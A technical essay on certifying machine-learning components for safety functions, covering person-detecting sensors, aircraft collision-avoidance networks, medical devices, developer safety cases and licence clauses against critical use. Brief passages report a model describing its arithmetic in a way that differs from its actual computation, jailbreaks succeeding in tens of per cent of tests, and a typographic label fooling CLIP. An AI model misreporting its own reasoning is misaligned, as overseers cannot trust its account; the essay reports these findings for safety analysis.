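Factory sensors come closer to the robot arm's stop function, and one that uses machine learning has reached a safety integrity level (SIL). Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the Czech company's camera sensor, NeuraSafe, had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor stops a machine or prevents it from starting when it recognises a person in a critical zone. Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering weekly, attributes the certificate to TÜV in *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích*, but doesn't specify which TÜV organisation issued it. According to the article, the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an outer warning zone and stop it when they enter the inner one.

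Here a learned model performs the safety function, which is the first role in the robot example. Its SIL 1 rating is one level below the default SIL 2 for a robot's protective stop. A builder could use it where a risk assessment supports SIL 1, as in the earlier example of the arm that runs only one shift a day. Invanta was already working on higher levels.

Neither account describes the network's size or the evidence that the assessor accepted, so other developers cannot use NeuraSafe as a template. The operating record of an earlier product, NeuraSmart, would not have been enough for the next level, SIL 2. Invanta had sold just over 70 units since 2021. Even if 70 of them had run continuously for four years without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated about 2.5 million hours, short of the 3 million needed for the least strict end of SIL 2. Those hours would count only if Invanta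 could show that the two sensors work in the same way.

Person detection has been certified at SIL 2 and PL d, but apparently without a learned model. Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) covers an ultrasonic sensor for mobile robots and other machines at both levels. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* reports that exida assessed the sensor and that its dangerous failure rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A rate at that limit would take up about a quarter of the 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ allowed for the robot arm's complete stop function.

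The certificate requires the sensor to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability", which avoids the problem of defining a person. Engineers can test this with objects of known size, and the requirement covers crouching workers as well as standing ones. However, a box or a trolley can also stop the machine. Technický týdeník describes the same drawback in laser barriers, which may react to a passing vehicle or a drop of water, and presents the ability to tell people from objects as NeuraSafe's main advantage. That ability is also the hardest part to specify and verify, and a designer who can tolerate unnecessary stops may not need AI.

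No learned person detector seems to have a public certificate at SIL 2 or PL d yet, though product descriptions can suggest otherwise. LUIS Technology's *World innovation* advertises an AI camera that detects people around commercial vehicles and lists ASIL B among its safety features, but that level applies to the camera's communication. It covers faults in transmitting a warning, not the network's failure to recognise a person.

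Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* applies the life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 to person detection in industry. In a bachelor's thesis with the Swedish research institute RISE, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) used the same specification and two machinery standards to build a small network that decides who may enter a restricted area. Its best version was right 97% of the time in tests on a limited group of people in one unchanging place. If every error were dangerous, a 3% failure rate would fall within the low-demand band for SIL 1. The students concluded that the work needs a larger and more varied dataset, wider tests and further adaptation of the standards.

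### Small networks in aircraft

Aviation authorities have concentrated on much smaller and more limited models than those in cars. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the data, the training and the finished model are sound, in place of the checks that DO-178C requires for written code. The paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

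EASA also did not expect to accept machine learning in software at design assurance levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The highest level left is C, where a failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal to turn its guidance into formal specifications.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, have been preparing a joint process standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They limited the first issue to models that learn from examples with known correct answers (supervised learning) and finish training before they enter service. A large generative model does not fit this description. It learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text or image data, and developers often train it further by rewarding good answers. As a result,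 there is no set of correct outputs for each aviation task to check it against.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, normally looks up its advice in tables that take up more than two gigabytes. Researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, which describe the distance, direction and speed of the two aircraft, and six hidden layers of 50 nodes, with 13,305 adjustable numbers in total. The output is one of five pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

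In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved mathematically that the networks have certain properties. For example, the networks they checked always advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The proof covers every combination of inputs in those ranges, which testing cannot do. The team also found that one network violated a different property, and their method produced the exact inputs that caused the wrong advice.

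The networks were a research prototype, and nobody certified them for service. They are still a useful comparison because the tables gave a complete specification, and engineers could express "straight ahead" as a range of angles. The camera at the robot arm supplies thousands of inputs, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them. A proof about a general-purpose model would face both difficulties, with billions of weights instead of 13,305.

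### Medical devices and tolerable error

Medical regulators have accepted far more learned models than car or aircraft regulators have. By January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology.

The FDA does not give these models an integrity level. Under IEC 62304, manufacturers put software in class A if it cannot lead to injury, class B if the injury would not be serious, and class C if it could be serious or fatal. The standard requires a detailed design of every software unit only for class C. The FDA accepts the standard as evidence of an orderly process, but it decides separately whether the device is safe and effective for its stated use. For most devices, the manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk have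 their own procedure, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first device of its kind to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. It uses neural networks to detect signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. It recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in a year. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of those who had the disease at the relevant stage and about 90% of those who did not. The developers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% before the trial.

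A safety function that failed on 13% of demands would not even reach SIL 1, which allows at most 10%. The FDA could still accept the device because many people with diabetes do not have their eyes examined. The disease also usually progresses slowly enough for a later test to help, whereas a robot arm can injure someone the first time its safety function fails. If misses in successive years were independent, the device would miss the disease twice in the same patient in only 1.7% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, since whatever hid the disease the first time may still be there.

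At least one authorised device uses a foundation model. In 2025 the FDA cleared software from the radiology company Aidoc that searches CT scans for possible rib fractures and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. Aidoc built it on CARE1, a model it trained for many medical imaging tasks. CARE1 is broader than a detector for one condition but much narrower than a general-purpose model that can also write text and code. The software's function carries little risk because the radiologist reads every scan anyway, and a scan with a missed fracture keeps its ordinary place in the queue.

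### What the accepted cases share

Where an assessor or regulator has clearly accepted the learned component itself, the model chooses from very few answers. NeuraSafe reports whether a person is in a zone, IDx-DR determines whether to refer a patient, and Aidoc's software determines whether to flag a scan. People can establish the right answer for each test case and count the errors. The UN driving rules allow systems with a much wider range of behaviour, but compensate by requiring evidence about the whole vehicle and monitoring for as long as it is in use.

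In the medical cases, a further check, such as the radiologist's review or the next year's test, can also catch an error before it harms anyone. NeuraSafe has less of this protection because a person it fails to detect may already be within reach of the machine. Its certificate is for the lowest safety integrity level (SIL).

A model's size has mattered less to regulators than the scope of its task. Aidoc obtained FDA clearance for software built on a broad model, CARE1, by limiting the software to one finding, rib fractures, on one type of scan. The clearance covers that software, not CARE1 itself, so each new use of the model needs its own evidence and authorisation.

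## Is generality itself a bar to certification?

The FDA cleared Aidoc's rib-fracture software without clearing the broad model underneath it. Some safety researchers think this limit applies to every general-purpose model, so that an authority can certify particular uses but never the model itself. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety claim makes sense only for a stated use in a stated environment.
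2. A general-purpose model, taken alone, has neither.
3. So nobody can certify a safety claim about the model alone.

Safety engineers already make safety claims about a specific use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. As the chemical plant example showed, even the required failure rate depends on whom the system endangers, so a model without a specified use has no required rate to meet.

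Developers describe their models as, for instance, assistants or coding tools, but these descriptions don't specify what the hazard is, who is nearby or how often the model may fail.

### What two critics conclude

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend the argument as it applies to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. In their view, a model's score on puzzles and other general tasks cannot support a claim about command and control or target selection. They add that assessing "general" safety would make evaluating risk intractable.

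They do not rule out that a general-purpose model could pass. They write that defence and safety-critical systems must meet established risk thresholds and that foundation models are "no exception". Each use therefore needs its own assessment, and they expect models to do badly because training for general tasks adds ways to fail. They also want democratic institutions, rather than developers, to decide how much risk is acceptable. In this they follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who held that engineers should calculate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people.

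Their supporting claim that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the training data is too strong, because general-purpose models have since proved new theorems. Their argument would work just as well with the weaker claim that nobody can reliably predict how a model will perform in a situation unlike those in its tests.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) goes further and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. In this tradition, safety depends on how all the parts of a system behave together, including operators, work instructions and surroundings, so a component's reliability doesn't determine whether it causes harm. An accurate face-recognition system can do harm in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a group. Pilots can safely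 use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because they also have live measurements and training for sudden changes.

Taken literally, the oxymoron also applies to a brake, since no brake is safe in isolation. IEC makes a similar point when it reserves the final SIL for a complete safety function. Dobbe's separate argument about complexity does set general-purpose models apart. The strength of steel limits what a machine designer can build, but software has no such limit, so it can grow until people no longer understand it. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility", and Dobbe considers large generative models its most extreme example. Companies that build products on somebody else's model make the problem worse, because the programmers are then further from the people who know the workplace.

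Dobbe concludes that for many safety-critical uses engineers should build simpler models instead. This is sensible advice for the robot arm, where a small model that only detects people would be easier to specify and analyse. But the advice rests on an engineering judgement, not a definition, and evidence could count against it. A large model has been trained on far more pictures of people, and might miss fewer of those who crouch or carry boxes. If so, the builder would have to choose between a component that is easier to understand and one that makes fewer mistakes.

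### One frozen model, one job

The best reply to the critics is to accept that a safety claim must specify a use, and then to specify one. The robot builder takes one version of a model, fixes its weights, gives it one written instruction, connects one type of camera and accepts only the answers "stop" and "continue". The builder then asks an assessor to confirm systematic capability 2 for a single function, detecting a person within two metres of the arm, under listed conditions. The model is now a component with stated assumptions of use, like Red Hat's version of Linux. Other uses of the same weights have no bearing on the claim.

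Generality does not by definition rule out certification, because a model with many abilities can still have one specified use in one product. The builder still has to show that the model qualifies for the certificate.

The model's job also has to stay narrow. A car supplier would call such a model a safety element out of context, meaning a part developed without a specific vehicle in mind. McDermid and colleagues have found that even simple parts are difficult to assess this way. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might put one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive the rear wheels only. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A certificate for "person detection in factories" would raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, so the builder's best chance is to assess the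 model inside one product.

### Problems that engineering can solve

Provider updates are the easiest problem, because a builder who holds the weights can freeze them. A hosted model is less suitable, even if the provider promises not to alter it, because providers tend to retire old versions within a few years and a factory robot may work for more than a decade. If someone discovers a weakness in a frozen model, however, it stays in every robot until the builder has retrained or replaced the model and repeated the assessment.

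Engineers can also make the output repeatable, as the Thinking Machines team showed when it got 1,000 identical answers. After a near miss, the builder can then feed the recorded image to the same model, get the same wrong "continue", and vary the image to find out what changes the answer.

The model also doesn't need most of the software and connections it usually runs with. Engineers can remove its network access, tools, memory of earlier images and any channel through which a user could type an instruction. They can check these changes with ordinary methods, because the changes involve only ordinary hardware and software. But they don't remove any abilities in the model's weights.

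### What the builder still cannot specify

As discussed under route 3S, nobody has a complete description of the images that show a person. This problem is not specific to general-purpose models. NeuraSafe's developers must have faced it too, and their sensor still reached SIL 1.

A builder using a general-purpose model may also mistake the instruction for a specification. An instruction such as "answer stop if any part of a person is within two metres of the arm" reads like a requirement, which programmers in a conventional project would turn into code. Here it is only another input to the model, and nothing guarantees that the weights implement it. Rewording it slightly could change some answers without making any of them more correct.

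Abilities that a task doesn't require can interfere even with a two-word output. In 2021, OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple and showed it to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. A current model may avoid this mistake, and the builder can test for it. Listing all the other abilities that could affect the decision is harder, because nobody recorded them when the model acquired them.

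Models can also react to changes in an image that a person would hardly notice. For the robot arm, such changes are more likely to come from dust on the lens or an ageing lamp than from a deliberate attack. Tests can include dusty lenses and dim lamps, but only some of their combinations.

McDermid and colleagues describe methods that engineers could use for part of this work. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team uses a list of guidewords to identify possible deviations, then asks how each might arise and what harm it could do. For the robot, "omission" means that the model fails to stop the arm although someone is near, and "commission" means that it stops the arm for no reason. The team can do this without looking inside the model. When they then look for the causes, engineers can trace a conventional controller's missing stop back to a stuck relay or a wrong comparison in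 the code, but they can usually trace the model's only as far as its output, "continue".

### How far researchers can explain an answer

Interpretability researchers try to extend that analysis by identifying what happens inside a network. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and traced which internal features influenced which others. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

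An assessor would welcome this kind of evidence because it comes from an intervention, not just a plausible explanation. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse.

The same study gives a reason to distrust a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model combined an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught at school. McDermid and colleagues see some value in the reasoning that newer models write out before answering, but say it is unclear how accurately this text reflects what the model does.

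Even if engineers could label every part of a detector, they would still need to know how those parts combine when, for example, someone crouches behind a trolley. Explaining one past answer isn't enough, because the assessor wants to know how the detector handles every image the requirement covers.

Neural-network verification can prove a property for many inputs at once, as in the proofs about the small collision-avoidance networks. The tools have improved since then, and their annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But proofs for image networks mostly cover small changes to a given picture, and the largest general-purpose models are thousands of times bigger than that classifier.

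One technique, randomised smoothing, can handle much larger models because it treats the model as a black box. Engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the model on each and take the most common answer. If that answer appears with probability at least p, greater than one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change as long as the image changes by less than

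R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, R is about 0.5.

That is a very small change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an R of 0.5 allows each of them to shift by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A different jacket changes the image far more. Engineers also have to estimate p, typically from thousands of runs per image, which is slow for a function that must stop an arm immediately. The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the model misses the person in the original image, the method may show that it also misses them in slightly changed versions.

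AI systems that write computer-checked proofs may make verification less work and extend it to larger networks. They would still need a mathematical statement to prove. For the robot arm, this would be something like "every image that contains a person leads to a stop", and nobody can yet mathematically define the set of images that contain a person.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

Jones (2025) argues in a mailing-list message, *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, that factories have always relied on people whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Another subscriber had raised two common objections to language models, that no prescribed measures exist for evaluating their safety integrity and that their behaviour is a mystery even to their creators. Jones answered each with "The same can be said about humans," and added that engineering rules often lack a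 basis in research too.

This is partly true, since software integrity levels are set partly by convention. But weak evidence for conventional software does not strengthen the evidence for a model.

People in safety-critical jobs, such as pilots, train drivers and doctors, need licences, and a fairly short examination is informative because examiners know a great deal about people in general. A learner driver who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will also brake for one in a yellow coat. A model that passes the same examination might not, and the examiner's experience with people does little to help predict where it will fail.

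When functional-safety engineers analyse a process plant, they commonly assume that even a human operator with a clear alarm and enough time to react will fail one time in ten. That rate is just outside the SIL 1 band, so a model that only matched the operator would get no integrity level. To reach SIL 2 for a low-demand function, a model would have to fail less than a tenth as often.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold, partly because AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures. This difference is more serious when a model is copied across many machines. If one worker overlooks a crouching colleague, someone at the next bench may notice, but a thousand robots with the same frozen model will all overlook a person under the same conditions.

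The comparison is more useful where a model would replace a person and no better safeguard is available. A hospital with no specialist on duty at night may reasonably ask whether a model makes fewer mistakes than the doctor who is there. The answer helps the hospital weigh benefit against harm, as the FDA does, but it does not give the model a SIL.

### Average accuracy and dangerous failures

Suppose a diagnostic model and a group of doctors work through the same simulated emergency cases. The model reaches the right diagnosis 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

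Such a large difference would be a serious argument for using the model to support doctors. But the model would still be wrong in 20% of cases, which would be twice the upper limit for SIL 1 if every error counted as a dangerous failure on demand.

Some diagnostic errors are harmless, such as confusing two diseases that have the same treatment, while others are fatal. Average accuracy counts them equally. If one in twenty errors were dangerous for both the model and doctors, the model would make a dangerous error in 1% of cases and doctors in 2.65%. But if one in four of the model's errors were dangerous, its rate would rise to 5%, almost twice that of the doctors, even though it is more accurate overall. A hospital cannot tell from accuracy scores alone which of these situations it is in.

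In the robot arm example, suppose a person is too close in 1% of the images. A model that always answers "continue" is right 99% of the time but fails every time a person is too close. A model that stops for every person, but also stops needlessly in a tenth of the other images, is right only 90.1% of the time but has no dangerous failures. The second model is much safer, although a factory manager might stop using it because of the needless stops.

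A dangerous-failure rate also depends on how often demands occur. If an emergency department sees five patients an hour and makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases, it averages one such error every 20 hours. The most lenient limit for a continuous SIL 1 function is a rate 5,000 times lower. Nobody has proposed diagnosis as a SIL 1 function, and doctors can often correct a first diagnosis later. But a builder who wants to cite a model's excellent test scores for a protective stop has to identify which errors are dangerous, then convert their rate per case into a rate per hour.

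### Safety cases by AI developers

AI developers have begun to write safety cases of their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

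OpenAI's training safety guidelines resemble engineering practice in several ways. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case has to cover the training itself, the sealed environment in which the model runs, and live monitoring. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing the affected runs if someone discovers a flaw that could undermine the case, such as a new security weakness.

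However, these safety cases concern different dangers. McDermid and colleagues call the developers' work "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do, regardless of where people use it. Traditional "downstream" safety starts with a hazard in one setting and works back to its causes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is an upstream document because it covers catastrophic risks under one law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise covers a model from research to release, with measures such as containment, monitoring and protection against misuse. A model could pass all these checks and still miss a hazard in a particular setting, such as a worker under a bench.

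The typical arguments also differ. McDermid and colleagues review one proposal with four: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model can be trusted to behave as intended, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. They doubt that testers can establish the first without understanding the model. They also warn that an AI adviser may share the model's blind spots, especially if both learned from the same data.

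The target for a downstream system may be one failure in a million operations or fewer, whereas attempts to bypass models' safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of tests. McDermid and colleagues add that how much this gap matters depends on how the model is used. For a robot arm that accepts no text from users, the success rate of malicious prompts is weak evidence about the risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the borrowed term "safety case". They point out that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a robustness target, whereas in engineering a risk analysis sets the target and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. If the same company does both, it can choose a target that its model already reaches.

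Independence is another weak point. IEC 61508 requires an assessor from a separate organisation at SIL 4. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The newer guidelines give auditors access, but everyone who can veto a training run works for OpenAI.

A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company's decision to dismiss them has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's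 *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. These accounts come from people in dispute with their former employer or critical of it, but an outside assessor would not depend on the company for a job.

McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of safety case. The developer would write one module about the general-purpose model, the builder would write another about the model's specific purpose, and a third would cover the whole system, including its people and protections. The developer could list known weaknesses, such as poor performance when conditions differ from the training data. For a self-driving car, engineers would then ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to matter. For the robot arm, they would ask the same about two factories with different lighting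 and work clothes.

Working out which specific hazards such general weaknesses create is still a research problem. A builder who received OpenAI's safety case would learn how the company contained and monitored the model during training, but would have to measure separately how often the model overlooks a person.

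## What did licence clauses against critical use achieve?

Software companies seldom measure how often their ordinary products fail dangerously. Many instead use their licences to warn customers against relying on the product where a failure could injure people. These exclusions became common in the 1990s, and AI providers have since adopted similar terms. The history of the older clauses gives some idea of whether such terms keep software out of safety-critical use, and who pays when they don't.

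### How the clauses spread

Sun Microsystems, which created the programming language Java, did much to popularise the clauses. In the licence for an early test version of Java, Sun Microsystems (1995) only refused to vouch for the software's suitability. By June 1996, Microsoft was including a more specific warning in the licence for its operating system Windows NT Workstation 4.0. Microsoft described Java as "not fault tolerant" and not intended for control equipment in hazardous environments, such as nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life-support machines and weapons systems.

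The warning covered Java but not Windows itself. Tech Monitor hoped Microsoft was trying to "give people the Java jitters", but according to some versions of the notice, Sun's contract required Microsoft to include it. Tech Monitor also hoped the power industry had other reasons not to control nuclear plants with applets (small Java programs).

In Sun's licence for Java 1.1, quoted by Hermann (1998) in *Java's capabilities*, the customer "warrants that it will not use or redistribute the Software" for the on-line control of aircraft or air traffic, or for the design, construction, operation or maintenance of a nuclear facility. Other companies wrote similar promises into their contracts, and Law Insider's *Common use of NOTE ON JAVA SUPPORT Clause in Contracts* includes two of these promises. Sun did not always require the promise. Sipek, in *Licenses can be amusing*, quotes a Java licence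 that mentions only nuclear facilities and disclaims fitness for them without forbidding any use.

### Four kinds of clause

The clauses take four main forms, with different consequences for a company that wants to use ordinary software in the robot arm's protective stop:

- A ban, like the promise in the Java 1.1 licence. The robot builder breaks the contract by using the software, even if the robot never hurts anyone.
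- A disclaimer of fitness. In one of its source code licences, Sun Microsystems "specifically disclaims any express or implied warranty of fitness" for "High Risk Activities". The builder may use the software but can't claim that Sun promised it would be suitable.
- A shift of duty to the user. Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, tells anyone who uses its products in dangerous applications to take "all appropriate fail-safe, backup, redundancy, and other measures". The builder may go ahead but has to add protection, such as a laser scanner.
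- A ban unless the vendor consents in writing, which is the approach of Tridium, a maker of building-automation software. The builder has to ask first, so Tridium can examine the design or refuse.

Some vendors combine a disclaimer with a restriction on use. In another licence, Sun Microsystems disclaims fitness and makes the customer promise not to "knowingly" use the software for aircraft control or nuclear facilities, and to pass the notice on to end users. Because the restriction covers only knowing use, a distributor who doesn't know that a customer runs a nuclear plant has not broken it.

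As early as February 1997, a version of Microsoft's Windows NT licence made users responsible for monitoring speech recognition and correcting its errors. Microsoft warned that speech recognition, which makes statistical guesses as general-purpose models do, is "inherently a statistical process" and that errors are part of it. Making users correct errors is reasonable for dictating a letter, since they can read the text before sending it. But if a robot arm's speech recognition mishears a command as "continue", a person standing next to the arm has no time to correct the error.

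### The dispute over one word

Bans caused particular trouble in open source software, whose licences are supposed to let anyone use the code for any purpose. Sun and Oracle added a sentence about nuclear facilities to the short, permissive BSD licence, and two versions of that sentence are in circulation. In one, which ScanCode LicenseDB lists as *Oracle BSD-Style with Nuclear Restrictions*, the user acknowledges that the software is "not designed, licensed or intended for use" in a nuclear facility. The other, listed as *BSD 3-Clause No Nuclear Warranty*, leaves out "licensed". According to a note in the second entry, the first version withholds a licence for nuclear use, while the second only disclaims suitability.

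In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a computer game, a US appeals court ruled that going beyond what a licence permits can be copyright infringement, while breaking a separate promise by the customer is only a breach of contract. A vendor that writes "not licensed" for critical use may therefore be able to ask a court to stop that use as an infringement, but a vendor that only disclaims suitability has no such claim.

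Sun and Oracle seem to have chosen the wording without studying the hazards of each program. The not-licensed version came with sample code for a Java tutorial. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Sun No High Risk Activities License* has similar wording and comes from a file that helps programmers format text for printing.

In July 2000, Justin Wells asked on a mailing list whether an open source licence could forbid any use that risked death or injury. sambc (2000) called this a good point in *prohibiting use that would result in death or personal injury* and quoted Wells's reasoning. Wells argued that developers in many jurisdictions cannot disclaim liability for something that might kill or seriously injure someone, so companies prohibit the use instead. Otherwise, a victim might argue that a developer who permitted every use was negligent in not making the software suitable for critical ones. Wells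 thought the ban was reasonable but saw that it conflicted with the rule that open source licences must not exclude any field of endeavour.

Johnson (2000), in *prohibiting use that would result in death or personal injury*, was less worried. Johnson expected lawyers to sue everyone involved after a reactor accident, including whoever paved the car park, and warned that "No disclaimer will keep you out of court." But the lawyers would concentrate on the reactor company and its contractors, who could read the source code and chose to use it anyway. Johnson considered a lawsuit against the author of free software very unlikely, and advised people who sell software to buy liability insurance.

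Developers of Debian, a version of Linux with a similar rule on fields of endeavour, discussed Sun's nuclear clause in May 2003. Henning Makholm objected that Sun could protect itself with a disclaimer. A ban also exposed users to a lawsuit from Sun. Baker (2003) replied that vendors had introduced such clauses because a court might reject an ordinary disclaimer after a deadly failure, when the damages could be enormous. But Baker thought Debian could probably accept the clause if Sun removed the word "licensed". Users would then have to understand that the software was not built for nuclear plants, but could still use it there.

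None of these participants cited legal authority for their views. Open source developers could accept a warning, but objected mainly to giving the author control over what users do. If a developer publishes an AI model's weights under an open source licence, that licence can likewise include a warning against critical use but not a ban.

### Ordinary software in ships, plants and hospitals

On 21 September 1997, the US Navy cruiser USS Yorktown lost control of its propulsion. The Navy was using the ship to test whether PCs running Windows NT could reduce the crew's workload and operating costs. According to Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998), someone entered bad data into a database, the software tried to divide by zero, and computers on the ship's network crashed. Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998) adds that the ship was dead in the water for nearly three hours. Navy officials attributed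 the failure to a petty officer who had entered a zero while calibrating a fuel valve, not to Windows.

The Yorktown clearly used a general-purpose operating system in a critical role, but the Navy may not have broken a licence by doing so. In Microsoft's standard licences from June 1996 and February 1997, the exclusion of weapons systems applies only to Java. If the Navy bought Windows NT on those terms, it was free to run a ship's engines with it. It may instead have negotiated its own contract.

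In January 2003, the Slammer worm, which spread through Microsoft's database software, disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the operators had an analogue backup. A licence exclusion may have applied. Miller (2001) quotes a message in which another mailing-list member says that every piece of Microsoft software came with a clause on "High Risk Activities", including nuclear facilities. The Windows NT licences show that this was not true of every product, and it is unclear which terms applied at Davis-Besse. Even if the quoted clause did apply, it is a disclaimer, so a plant operator would not have broken it by using the software.

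Under Microsoft's licence for Windows Embedded, the version it sold for computers built into other equipment, users "may not use" the software where a malfunction would create a foreseeable risk of injury or death. Microsoft also promoted Windows Embedded to makers of medical devices. That is consistent with the ban if a device's failure would only delay an examination, but it is hard to tell whether the ban covers a machine that monitors patients.

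In May 2017, hospitals learned how much medical equipment runs on Windows when the WannaCry malware affected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's National Health Service. Whether any manufacturer had ignored a ban on critical use depends on the terms under which it had obtained Windows. Complying with IEC 62304, the medical software standard, would not have exempted a manufacturer from such a ban.

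These cases show that ordinary software was used in critical settings, but they are poor evidence of how many people the clauses deterred. If an engineer read an exclusion and chose another product, there was no incident to report. However, the engineers most likely to read such clauses carefully also had other reasons to avoid ordinary software. For example, an assessor would not have accepted standard Windows for a robot's protective stop, whatever the licence terms.

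### The CrowdStrike outage

In a more recent case, a clause against critical use was clearly in force. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), emergency call centres in Phoenix and Portland could still answer 911 calls but had to handle them without computerised dispatch. In Middletown, Ohio, police warned that 911 calls were not getting through. The update also affected fire alarms in Ocean City, Maryland, that automatically contact the fire department.

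Some agencies recovered quickly. The New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024) switched to backup systems and had its 911 servers fully working again by about 4 a.m. Hospitals reported effects ranging from almost none to delayed or cancelled procedures and diverted patients, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals*. Some hospitals were also affected because their local emergency call centres were down.

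The day after the outage, Thomas (2024) quoted CrowdStrike's standard terms on a mailing list. CrowdStrike describes its products as "not fault-tolerant" and not for use in communication systems, "direct or indirect life-support systems", or anywhere a failure could cause death, severe injury or property damage. The wording is close to Sun's but covers much more. Sun's list includes "aircraft navigation or communication systems", while CrowdStrike lists communication systems separately. Read literally, CrowdStrike's terms exclude every 911 line, and the property-damage clause excludes most factories.

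CrowdStrike nevertheless had customers in these places. On the day of the outage, Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) reported that 41 US states used the company, for services ranging from 911 systems to commuter trains. Some may have had individual contracts with different wording, which the standard terms allow. A hospital that removed its security software to comply with the clause might also have become less safe, because it would have been easier to attack.

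The rest of the contract gives customers little reason to take the exclusion as a ban. The next sentence makes customers responsible for "safe use" of the products "in such applications and installations", as if CrowdStrike expects some customers to use them there. CrowdStrike can suspend a customer immediately for breaching certain restrictions, including one on publishing performance data about its products, but critical use is not on that list. To end a contract over critical use, CrowdStrike would have to argue that the customer had committed a material breach, then give 30 days' notice.

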